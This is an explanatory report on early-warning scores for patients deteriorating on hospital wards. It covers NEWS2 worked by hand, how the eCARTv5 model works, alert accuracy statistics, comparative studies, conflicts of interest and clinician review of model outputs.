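# Early-warning models for patients deteriorating in hospital: validation, limits across patient groups, and clinician review

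## How hospital deterioration scores work

A hospital deterioration score estimates how likely a ward patient is to become dangerously ill soon, usually within the next 24 hours. It predicts clinical deterioration, a worsening that ends in death or in transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) write in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate.

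Hospital deterioration scores come in two kinds. For a bedside score, a nurse looks up each vital sign, such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, in a points table and adds up the points. A deterioration model is software that uses statistics or machine learning to calculate a risk score from the electronic health record, which includes blood tests and nursing assessments as well as vital signs. Both are meant to bring a nurse or doctor to deteriorating patients sooner, not to make a diagnosis.

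### Why wards miss deterioration

In intensive care, monitors track a patient's vital signs continuously. On an ordinary ward, nursing staff take them every 6 to 12 hours, according to *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration*, and each nurse looks after many more patients than a nurse in a post-anaesthesia recovery unit does. If a patient has normal readings at 10 p.m. and starts to bleed at 11 p.m., staff may not measure the falling blood pressure until morning.

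Staff also miss some planned checks. In a Europe-wide survey cited in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, 27% of nursing staff reported missing some necessary patient surveillance. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, found that ward staff often did not record vital signs, and that no one has established how often they should take them.

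Patients who deteriorate often show warning signs beforehand. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older bedside score, is already raised a day before an intensive care admission or other serious event, and it climbs as the event approaches. A senior surgeon interviewed for *Perceptions on the Use of Wearable Sensors and Continuous Monitoring* said that, in hindsight, there was always a sign hours before anyone noticed. But many patients who recover without incident also have a fast pulse or low blood pressure at some point, and a score has to tell the two groups apart in advance.

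Trials so far give little support for continuously monitoring every ward patient. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, a professional body, reviewed 14 studies for its 2023 guideline. Pooling the randomised trials gave a relative risk of hospital death of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.38), which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The society made no recommendation on routine use, and SIGN's *3-year scoping report* (2026), an evidence check by the Scottish guideline body, found no reason to change Scottish advice on the point. Most wards therefore still depend on readings taken hours apart, and a score is a way to get more information from those readings.

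A score is useful only if someone can act on it. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical-care staff who come to ward patients when called. They assess the patient, treat what they can on the ward, support breathing if needed, and help decide whether the patient should move to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. A ward nurse or doctor usually calls the team. In England, a scheme called Martha's Rule also lets patients and families request an urgent review by a different team, and NHS England expects every acute hospital trust to have it fully in place during 2026/27.

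### A bedside score worked by hand

Hospitals across the English health service use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of six vital signs, according to how far the reading lies from a healthy range, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Take a patient who is awake and breathing ordinary room air, with these readings:

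| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 22 breaths a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 beats a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

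None of these readings is alarming alone, but together they score 7, the threshold for an emergency response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires observations at least every 12 hours for a patient who scores 0 and every 4 to 6 hours for one who scores 1 to 4. At 5 or more, observations become hourly and the nurse requests an urgent assessment. At 7 or more, the nurse informs the medical team immediately, a team with critical-care skills assesses the patient as an emergency, and vital signs are monitored continuously.

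The arithmetic is easy to follow, which is useful on a busy ward, but a small difference in one measurement can change the response. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths a minute instead of 22, the respiratory rate would have scored no points and the total would have been 5, which calls for urgent review by ward staff but not an emergency team. Staff often measure respiratory rate inaccurately when they count it by hand.

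The points also rest partly on judgement, because the college's development group compared the weightings in earlier scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. The group considered adding points for age but decided against it because age relates to acute illness in a complicated way. NEWS2 does not use blood tests or a patient's earlier readings. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, give the example of a patient with a chronically high respiratory rate, who can set off the same alert repeatedly without any new decline.

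For these reasons the college treats the score as an aid. A nurse who is worried about a patient should escalate whatever the total.

### From the health record to an alert

Deterioration models are designed to use information that the points table leaves out. Three of them appear often in the research. eCART, from the San Francisco company AgileMD, predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its fifth version, eCARTv5, in June 2024. The Epic Deterioration Index is built into the software of Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The Rothman Index is an older composite score, built by statistical modelling and validated against deaths within 24 hours.

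eCARTv5 has the most fully published workings, so it serves here to show the steps.

The software computes a new score from the patient's record each time a nurse documents a vital sign. It combines that reading with laboratory results, demographic details and nursing entries such as the amount of oxygen the patient is receiving. It uses readings streamed from a monitor only after a health professional has confirmed them, and it discards physiologically impossible values as typing errors.

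**Derived inputs.** The model calculates 97 inputs from these data. Some are current values, and others summarise recent readings, such as the highest respiratory rate or lowest systolic pressure of the previous 24 hours. A different model, which Joshi and colleagues built at a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England, uses four inputs for each vital sign: the current value, the minimum and maximum over 12 hours, and the change from 12 hours earlier. If the respiratory rate of the patient in the table had risen steadily from 16 to 22 over those 12 hours, this model would receive 22, 16, 22 and +6. For a patient whose rate had stayed at 22, it would receive 22, 22, 22 and 0. NEWS2 would give both patients 2 points for respiratory rate.

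When a current value is missing, eCARTv5 generally uses the last recorded one, which is risky if that value is old.

**Gradient-boosted trees.** The inputs go into a large set of decision trees. A decision tree is a short run of yes-or-no questions: was the highest respiratory rate in the past day above 24? If so, was the lowest systolic pressure below 100? Each route through the questions ends in a number that pushes the estimated risk up or down. One such tree is a poor predictor. Boosting means that the training program builds the trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left behind, so that every tree adds a small correction. To score a patient, the software runs the inputs through all the trees, sums the corrections and converts the sum into a probability. (The questions above are invented, but respiratory rate, oxygen delivery, systolic pressure and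 heart rate were the inputs that mattered most in eCARTv5.)

Unlike a points table, the trees can weigh a measurement differently depending on the patient's other measurements. A pulse of 112 always scores 2 points in NEWS2, but in a set of trees it can count for more when blood pressure is falling and for less when it is steady. However, no one can redo the calculation at the bedside, and Churpek and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting the model among its limitations.

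Churpek and colleagues trained the trees on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and fitted the model to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would deteriorate before the block ended. Deterioration is so rare in any one block that a model could do well by always predicting none, so they discarded most of the uneventful blocks until half of the training examples ended in deterioration. A model trained on this mixture learns to rank patients by risk, but its raw probabilities are far too high for a real ward and need adjusting.

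eCARTv5 gives a score from 0 to 100, which its developers based on specificity. A score of 93 means that roughly 93% of scores not followed by deterioration are lower, not that the patient has a 93% chance of deteriorating. To guard against this misreading, the display also shows the odds of deterioration in the next 24 hours that the developers observed at that score.

By default, eCARTv5 classes a score of 93 or more as moderate risk and 97 or more as high risk, and it colours the patient's entry accordingly. The software does not order treatment, and each hospital writes its own procedure for each risk level. *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, AgileMD's registry entry, says clinicians consider the score, its trend and the patient's circumstances, then choose the next step using their own judgement and local protocol.

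### Counting right and wrong alerts

AgileMD tested eCARTv5 on live data from three health systems in 2023 and 2024. Its summary for the FDA, which Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* (2024) reproduces, covers 205,946 admissions and 21,516,964 scores. Scaled down to 100,000 scores, with the alert threshold at 93, the results look like this:

| | Deterioration within 24 hours | No deterioration | Total |
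|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (93 or more) | 646 | 6,621 | 7,267 |
| No alert | 677 | 92,056 | 92,733 |
| Total | 1,323 | 98,677 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorations that were preceded by an alert, here 646 out of 1,323 (48.8%). Specificity is the share of cases without deterioration in which the software gave no alert, here 92,056 out of 98,677 (93.3%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were followed by deterioration, here 646 out of 7,267 (8.9%), which means about ten false alerts for each correct one.

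A specificity of 93.3% and a positive predictive value of 8.9% can look contradictory. The explanation lies in the bottom row of the table, where only 1.3% of scores precede a deterioration. The software wrongly flags a small fraction (6.7%) of an enormous group, and the result swamps the correct alerts, which are about half of a tiny group. In symbols, with *p* for the event rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

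With a sensitivity of 48.8%, a specificity of 93.3% and 1.32% of scores preceding a deterioration, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 8.9%. If 10% of scores preceded a deterioration, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 45%. The FDA summary includes a real example of this effect. When AgileMD counted only deaths, not transfers to intensive care, sensitivity at the same threshold rose to 71.7%, but positive predictive value fell to 1.8% because only 0.2% of scores came within 24 hours before a death.

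Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a threshold of 97, the software would issue 3,138 alerts per 100,000 scores, of which 446 would be correct. Positive predictive value rises to 14.2% and sensitivity falls to 33.7%. No threshold improves both, so the choice depends on how many alerts a ward can answer and how harmful it is to miss a deteriorating patient.

These are counts of scores, and one patient produces many. The median admission in the live test had 74 scores, and the 7,303 admissions in which a patient deteriorated account for all the scores in the left-hand column, about 39 each. A patient who scores 80 twenty hours before a transfer and 95 six hours before it adds both a miss and a correct alert, so the 677 misses are not 677 overlooked patients. Similarly, the share of patients who set off at least one false alarm during a stay may well exceed the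 7% of scores that do so.

The labels "right" and "false" are also imprecise. If a nurse responds to an alert by treating the patient on the ward and so prevents a transfer to intensive care, the alert counts as false. Churpek and colleagues could not separate unexpected transfers from expected ones, so some of the alerts counted as right may have concerned transfers that staff were already arranging.

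Two further measures do not depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with deterioration scores higher than a randomly chosen case without. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1; eCARTv5 reached 0.828 in the live test. Because AUROC compares one case of each kind, it does not reflect how rare deterioration is, so a hospital that knows only the AUROC cannot tell how many false alarms its nurses will face.

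Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate. If a model gives a 10% risk to a thousand cases, about a hundred of them should deteriorate. AUROC does not measure this either, because doubling every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. The accuracy tables in the FDA summary do not cover calibration, but Churpek and colleagues examined it in the same live test. They found that predicted risk was close to the observed rate at low scores but too low at high ones, with a calibration intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07 (perfect agreement would be 0 and 1). If the two figures describe a single line on the log-odds scale, as is usual, predicted risks of 1%, 10% and 30% correspond to observed rates of about 1%, 12% and 37%. The model therefore somewhat underestimates the risk for the sickest patients, though it still ranks them near the top.

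### What supplemental use means

The FDA cleared eCART as a source of additional information that "does not replace the standard of care or clinical judgment". In practice, this means that patients whom the software does not flag, whether their score is low or missing, should still get every observation they would have had without it.

The table of 100,000 scores shows why the rule matters. Of the 92,733 scores below 93, which raised no alert, 99.3% were followed by 24 hours without deterioration. A system that never alerted would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The risk of deterioration was 0.7% after a score below 93, about half the already small 1.3% risk across all scores. Just over half of the scores that preceded a deterioration were below 93.

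A patient's total NEWS2 score determines how often staff check their vital signs, and a patient who scores 0 may wait 12 hours for the next check. A hospital that adds a deterioration model keeps this schedule and uses the model's alerts to prompt extra visits. Checking patients with low model scores less often would leave their eCART scores out of date for longer, because eCART computes a new score only when someone documents a vital sign.

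## Four views on how far to trust these scores

Using the software as a supplement protects the patients it misses, but the people who build, test and run these scores disagree about whether a hospital needs the software and how much weight staff should give an alert. Some would keep a published bedside score as the default, and others would add a machine-learning model that has passed large tests. Hospital leaders who have run alert programmes care more about who comes to the bedside than about which score prompted the visit. One group of sepsis researchers wants the software to withhold a score when its data are poor.

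### Keep the published bedside score

The Royal College of Physicians introduced the first NEWS in 2012 to give hospitals a standard way to recognise and respond to deterioration. According to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, a protocol for a systematic review, every ambulance trust in England and 76% of acute hospital trusts use its successor, NEWS2. A paramedic, an emergency nurse and a ward nurse can therefore describe a patient with the same score, and all of them can work out how it was calculated.

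Filip Haegdorens defends this kind of score in a letter to a resuscitation journal, *Predicting serious adverse events or a safety net* (2024), calling it "a highly valuable tool" for guiding care if staff apply it thoughtfully. *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score* (Holland and Kellett, 2023) reviews the score's benefits and drawbacks, and reports that its ability to predict death within 24 hours is well validated in multiple clinical settings.

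The points table is also public, so a nurse can recheck a total, a researcher can test the score in any hospital without asking a supplier, and a ward with no data feed can use it on paper. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut. Although they developed a competing model, they recommend NEWS as the standard comparator because it is publicly available, performs well and has clear thresholds. By contrast, they point out that no one has published a peer-reviewed study of how Epic developed and validated its Deterioration Index, even though Epic's record systems covered 48% of American hospital beds in 2022.

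*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a study of fifteen Danish hospitals, makes the most direct case against complex models. In the study, a machine-learning model correctly identified fewer than two additional deaths per 10,000 patients compared with NEWS. The paper adds that the practical advantage is probably smaller still, because staff can save only some of the patients they identify. The paper also considers simplifying NEWS by leaving out blood pressure and temperature. This would save about three minutes per patient encounter, which the paper equates to 98 full-time posts a year that could move from routine measurement to direct care. It calls for trials to settle the question, with whole groups of patients randomly assigned to the full or the shortened score.

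However, any gain per 10,000 patients can only be small, because few patients die within any given day. The Danish count also leaves out transfers to intensive care, which make up most of the deteriorations that eCART predicts.

The machine-learning model's advantage over NEWS also varies greatly with how ill patients are. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, summarises the published version of the Danish study. The model identified 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 than NEWS among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78 more among those with a score of 7 or more. In the high-scoring group, the shortened score identified 60 fewer deaths per 10,000. Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, would therefore use simple scoring for low-risk patients and keep the complex software for unstable ones. That is a sensible compromise, but patients who score 7 or more should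 already be getting an emergency assessment, so a better model may be more useful for deciding whom to see first, or how far to escalate treatment, than for finding new patients at risk.

### Add a well-validated machine-learning score

People who want to add a model point out that bedside scores still miss some deteriorating patients. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2021), who developed a British model called HAVEN, note that deterioration still goes unrecognised despite the widespread use of early warning scores and electronic records. Shah and colleagues (2021) write that using simple scores in hospitals has not reliably improved care or outcomes, possibly in part because the scores are only moderately accurate.

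Defenders of bedside scores can cite better results. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* mentions hospitals that reported 20% fewer deaths from sepsis and acute illness, and half as many cardiac arrests, after introducing manual scores. Other improvements in care over the same years may also have contributed. The accuracy of NEWS2 is easier to measure. One study cited in the review protocol found that a threshold of 5 points had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 86%, and that staff had to evaluate about eight patients for each one who deteriorated.

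Edelson and colleagues argue that a score that misses deterioration can give staff a false sense of security, and that if a score raises too many false alarms, staff may ignore it, or it may draw nurses and critical-care beds away from patients who need them more. The team says eCART likely does better because its trees handle both missing values and combinations of measurements, and because its trend inputs probably reduce false alarms from long-standing but stable conditions, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or end-stage kidney disease. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the past day's highest respiratory rate and lowest systolic pressure, appear in none of the other five scores they tested. Churpek and colleagues add that a single model for all causes of deterioration helps a wider range of patients than separate models for conditions such as sepsis.

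At the higher of the two thresholds in the Yale comparison, eCART found more deteriorating patients than NEWS with fewer alerts, which is how this position is usually summarized. At the lower threshold, eCART found 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations than NEWS but flagged about 41,500 fewer patients, so its only advantage there was sparing staff unnecessary alerts.

Yale New Haven Health introduced eCART across its hospitals in January 2024. Its chief quality officer, Deborah Rhodes, said in an announcement of the comparison that the choice rested on these findings and that false alarms "waste valuable clinical resources" (Yale New Haven Health, 2024). Her endorsement carries weight because she had to run the system afterwards, but it is not independent. She co-authored both the Yale comparison and the eCARTv5 validation study, and both papers list eCART's maker, AgileMD, among their affiliations.

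The same comparison does not support artificial intelligence in general, because NEWS outperformed both the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues conclude that early warning tools may need more oversight, and that developers should publish accuracy figures at every threshold. They also acknowledge that no one knows whether the models detect deterioration that clinicians have not already noticed. Churpek and colleagues also concede that accurate ranking may not improve outcomes, because staff must act on the score and the harm must be preventable.

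### Judge the whole response

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, built its alert programme around the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the weakest scores in the Yale comparison. The death rate among its high-risk patients still fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the programme began. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, says in the group's announcement that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm" (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026).

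That partnership took several years to build. The group first tried the index at its main academic hospital, where it worked out how and when to deliver alerts, trained clinicians and monitored the index's performance. It set up automatic notifications to the rapid response team so that alerts did not depend on a busy ward nurse passing them on. It extended the programme to ten more hospitals only after this work. Thomas Nahass, an intensive-care physician and the study's lead author, describes the aim as getting "a critical care eye on the patient sooner". Rapid response teams attended high-risk patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%.

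Other hospitals have organised the response differently. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff at Kaiser Permanente in northern California reviewed the records of high-risk patients and then passed their findings to the hospital's rapid response team. This review takes time but can filter out some false alarms before anyone goes to a ward. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model used at Stanford together with the intervention it triggered, and found that they were associated with fewer escalations in care.

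If these implementers are right, a hospital that buys a more accurate model but doesn't change who answers the alerts should expect little benefit. Their evidence is less decisive than O'Mahony's phrase suggests. RWJBarnabas jointly credits staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, and a study of the whole package cannot show how much each part, including the algorithm, contributed. Edelson and colleagues also observe that Kaiser's lower mortality came without any demonstrated improvement in the process of care. If the staff response explains the benefit, there should be some visible change in what staff did. A study of an earlier version of eCART did find such changes, with patients going to intensive care sooner and nurses rechecking vital signs more often.

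Even a well-trained team needs time to act. At the higher threshold in the Yale comparison, the median warning before deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index. The ideal lead time is unknown, but an hour leaves little time to assess a patient, start treatment and find a bed.

### Build the limits into the software

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, doubt that the person who receives a score will notice when it is unreliable, as this report has assumed so far. Their model, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data differ too much from its training examples. They list automation bias among the main barriers to using such models, and describe it as relying too much on a system's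 output instead of actively seeking information and assessing risk.

They worry most about reassuring scores. Suppose a patient shows no obvious sign of sepsis and staff have recorded few measurements. The gaps in the data may produce a low score, which may then give staff false confidence. On the screen, it looks the same as a low score based on a full set of normal results. If the software marks the case as indeterminate, staff at least know that it has not cleared the patient.

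Other researchers have proposed written labels that state a model's intended uses and give warnings, such as that it is unsuitable for some kinds of patient or hospital. Shashikumar and colleagues see their built-in check as an extension of this idea. It examines the data of one patient at one moment and does not rely on anyone remembering the label.

Some evidence shows how users behave in both situations. Edelson and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which clinicians were likely to follow an AI system even when it was biased. Shashikumar and colleagues cite a study in which a message marking unusual cases helped people detect and correct a model's mistakes. Together, these results support showing the warning on screen when the model is used, and they count against assuming that users cannot exercise judgement.

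A drawback of this approach is that COMPOSER gave no score for 14% to 25% of the time windows in its tests. Its developers admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause and attaching advice, such as ordering more blood tests. They designed the model for emergency departments and intensive care, where staff measure patients often. On an ordinary ward, where readings are hours apart, a check that is strict about missing data could leave many more patients without a score.

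### Where the views fit together

A hospital could combine much of all four positions. It could keep NEWS2 and its observation schedule, add a tested model, send the model's alerts to a trained team, and display "no score" when there are too few data. Rhodes, who chose eCART for its accuracy, says each hospital's process for responding is "equally important", and her hospitals use eCART's records of each response to improve their rapid response service. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a central team could use the algorithm as an extra check alongside normal care, an arrangement similar to Kaiser's.

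The positions conflict over nursing time. The Danish proposal would save minutes by not taking blood pressure for the score, but eCART relies heavily on that reading and would perform worse on a ward that stopped taking it routinely. More alerts also mean more visits. Rapid response activations among high-risk patients rose by about half at RWJBarnabas, and a hospital with a small team may not be able to handle that increase. When a result is indeterminate, someone also has to find out why the software gave no score and whether the patient needs attention.

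### The questions in dispute

Seven questions separate the four positions, and evidence could in principle settle each of them.

- How much accuracy does machine learning add? The Danish study counted deaths and found a small gain over NEWS. The Yale comparison also counted transfers to intensive care, and found a larger one.
- Does accuracy carry over to a new hospital? The Epic index did worse than NEWS at Yale, but appeared to do better in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, which defined deterioration differently.
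- Do alerts reduce deaths? If they do, hospitals also need to know whether the score, the training or the extra visits made the difference.
- Do the scores work equally well for all groups of patients? Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 ranked patients well in all 19 subgroups they tested. Good ranking does not rule out that a single threshold misses more patients in one group than in another.
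- How old may the input data be? eCARTv5 discards blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours, but its developers describe no such limit for other measurements.
- What should the software do with an unfamiliar patient? A score may mislead staff, while an indeterminate result may leave them unsure what to do.
- Does clinician review catch the software's mistakes? Every position relies on it to some extent, yet the experiment with biased advice suggests that clinicians may approve an error instead of correcting it.

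## Whether machine learning beats bedside scores

In the largest comparisons so far, the best machine-learning models rank ward patients by risk more accurately than NEWS does. The size of the advantage is harder to determine because researchers measure it in different ways. Some count only deaths, while others also count transfers to intensive care. Some use one score per patient, while others use every score recorded for a patient. These choices matter so much that researchers can find nearly the same relative gain in two studies and draw opposite conclusions.

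### The weak evidence before 2020

Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested such scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. Their checklist covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a study must pass on all four to be rated low risk, so the ratings don't mean that all 95 articles were wrong. But many of the faults were serious. Researchers often discarded patients with missing data. Of 84 external validations, 69 reported how well the score ranked patients, but only 13 checked calibration.

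The criticism applied to both bedside scores and computer models. The review covered NEWS, an early version of eCART and the model used at Kaiser Permanente.

Studies also differed in how they handled patients with dozens of readings. Of the 29 studies that built a score from data, 11 used several sets of observations per patient and 15 used one, usually the first of the stay. The other three were unclear on this point. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) suggests that such differences may explain why earlier reviews reached conflicting conclusions.

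### eCARTv5 and NEWS at 21 hospitals

The eCARTv5 validation was much larger than those early studies and tested the model outside the Illinois hospitals that supplied its training data. Churpek and colleagues ran eCARTv5 and NEWS on the stored records of 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. At alert thresholds of 93 for eCARTv5 and 5 for NEWS, about half of each system's scores from the 24 hours before a deterioration triggered an alert, but 9.0% of eCARTv5's alerts were correct, compared with 5.4% for NEWS. At the higher thresholds of 97 and 7, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 38.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.2%, compared with 28.0% and 9.9% for NEWS.

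The study also included eCARTv2, an older version that uses logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. Its AUROC was 0.775, barely better than NEWS. A computer and a larger set of inputs are evidently not enough. Churpek and colleagues attribute the newer version's lead to its decision trees, its trend inputs or its more recent training data, and their results cannot separate the three. (In the largest of the three health systems, their table puts the old version slightly ahead, 0.812 to 0.807, although their text says that eCARTv5 did best in every hospital. The table may have the old version's entries for two systems the wrong way round.)

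The later live test, which supplied the figures in the FDA summary, gave similar results: 0.828 for eCARTv5 and 0.767 for NEWS.

### Six scores on the same patients at Yale

Edelson and colleagues compared eCARTv5 with five other early-warning tools on 362,926 admissions to seven Yale New Haven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. The hospitals ranged from major academic centres to small community hospitals without trainees. In 16,693 of the admissions (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

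Each score has its own scale, so the researchers matched the thresholds to NEWS. They set each score's lower threshold where its sensitivity came closest to that of a NEWS of 5, and its upper threshold where its specificity matched that of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | Patients flagged, lower threshold | Deteriorations found, lower threshold | Patients flagged, upper threshold | Deteriorations found, upper threshold | Median lead time, upper threshold |
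|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

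At the upper threshold, eCARTv5 detected 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer patients. Its AUROC was 0.054 to 0.085 higher than NEWS's at each of the seven hospitals.

The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning in general. The paper calls the Epic and Rothman scores artificial intelligence, but the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine describes eCART as the only one of the six based on machine learning. If that description is right, Yale tested only one machine-learning model, which outperformed the other five scores.

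Two columns of the table are easy to misread because a deterioration counts as found if the patient's score crossed the threshold at any earlier point in the stay, even days before. At the lower threshold, a quarter of lead times were longer than 110 hours for NEWS and 94 hours for eCARTv5. An alert four days before a transfer may be unrelated to the transfer.

The researchers also recorded a lead time of zero hours for every deterioration that a score failed to flag. At the upper threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median lead time was zero. The Epic index missed 46%, so its median of one hour reflects missed patients more than late alerts. Among the patients it did flag, the median warning must have been close to 39 hours, the upper quartile for the whole group.

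Edelson and Churpek, who helped run the comparison, have a patent on eCART that earns royalties, and Edelson owns shares in AgileMD, which sells eCART. Churpek and another of eCART's developers did the statistical analysis with two Yale researchers. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work. The team tied every threshold to NEWS, which left it less room to choose settings that favored its own product, and the paper also gives results at many other thresholds. A repeat by people with no stake in eCART would still be useful.

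The comparison was also uneven because the Epic and Rothman scores came from live systems, whereas the team calculated eCARTv5 and NEWS afterwards from stored records, which include later corrections and backdated vital signs. Churpek and colleagues measured this difference in one health system, where eCARTv5 reached 0.825 on stored records and 0.817 live. That difference of 0.008 is too small to explain the gap of 0.087 between eCARTv5 and the Epic index. The comparison between eCARTv5 and NEWS is not affected, because the team calculated both from stored records.

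Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores while treating these patients, so any transfers those alerts prevented made the two scores look less accurate. Edelson and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that results were consistent between the four hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and the three that did not.

### Counting every score or one per patient

The same software has an AUROC of 0.828 in the FDA summary and 0.895 at Yale. The difference comes from the unit of analysis and the patients. Both studies counted the same outcome, ward deaths and transfers to intensive care within 24 hours.

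Churpek and colleagues counted every score. Edelson and colleagues drew one score at random from each admission, calculated the AUROC, and repeated the draw 100 times.

A model's AUROC can depend heavily on whether each patient contributes one score or every score counts. In an invented example, ten patients never deteriorate. Nine of them stay two days each and produce 20 low scores apiece. The tenth has severe chronic lung disease, stays 18 days and produces 180 high scores. An eleventh patient deteriorates, with scores between those two levels. If each patient contributes one score, the deteriorating patient outranks nine of the other ten, and the AUROC is 0.9. If every score counts, the tenth patient supplies half of the 360 scores in the comparison group, and the same model's AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing.

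Real wards are less extreme, but patients who stay a long time tend to be ill. Someone who deteriorates on the sixth day also contributes several days of earlier scores that count as uneventful, although many of them may already be high. Three other American studies, which used every score, reported lower AUROCs for all the early-warning scores they tested, and Edelson and colleagues attribute this to the counting method.

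The eCARTv5 validation allows a rough check, because one of its three health systems, in Connecticut and Rhode Island, is almost certainly Yale New Haven. The paper identifies the systems only by code, but their AUROCs on stored records were 0.861, 0.872 and 0.807. Whichever is Yale, eCARTv5 scored no higher than 0.872 there when every score counted, compared with 0.895 when only one score per admission did. Some of that gap may come from the years covered, because eCARTv5 also did better on admissions from 2020 onwards (0.849) than on earlier ones (0.824).

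eCARTv5's overall AUROC of 0.828 in the live test mostly reflects one health system, which supplied 80% of the scores. That system had the lowest AUROC, 0.817, while the other two reached 0.855 and 0.873. Its staff seem to have recorded respiratory rate less often, and the highest respiratory rate of the past day is eCARTv5's most important input.

Churpek and colleagues say that using many scores per patient did not bias their results, because they got similar results when they resampled patients at random 100 times. Resampling of this kind normally keeps all the scores of each patient it draws, so a long stay still counts for more than a short one. The check shows that the result does not depend on a few unusual patients, but it does not rule out bias from giving long stays more weight.

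Counting every score comes closer to measuring staff workload, because staff experience alerts one score at a time, while counting only each patient's highest score shows how many patients the software misses altogether. With eCARTv5 set at 97, the Yale figures for sensitivity are 42.5% per score and 76.1% per admission. The false-alarm rate is also higher per patient. Only 1.6% of the scores that did not precede a deterioration reached 97, but about 10% of the patients who never deteriorated had at least one score that high. At the lower threshold, about 17% did. A supplier could therefore make the software look better, without misstating either figure, by quoting sensitivity per admission and the false-alarm rate per score.

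Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends even more on the unit. The next table shows it for three American studies at thresholds that give a sensitivity of about 50%. Shah and colleagues simulated live use, with a prediction every hour.

| Study | What it counts | Correct alerts, machine learning | Correct alerts, NEWS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | One prediction per hour | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.7 |
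| Churpek and colleagues | Every score | 9.0% | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| Edelson and colleagues | One random score per admission | 17.3% | 9.5% | 1.8 |

The machine-learning figures differ fivefold between studies, partly because the patients and models differ, but their ratio to the NEWS figures is nearly the same. Despite the similar ratios, Shah and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested may be suitable for live use, while Edelson and colleagues concluded that eCART gives fewer false alarms and enough time to intervene.

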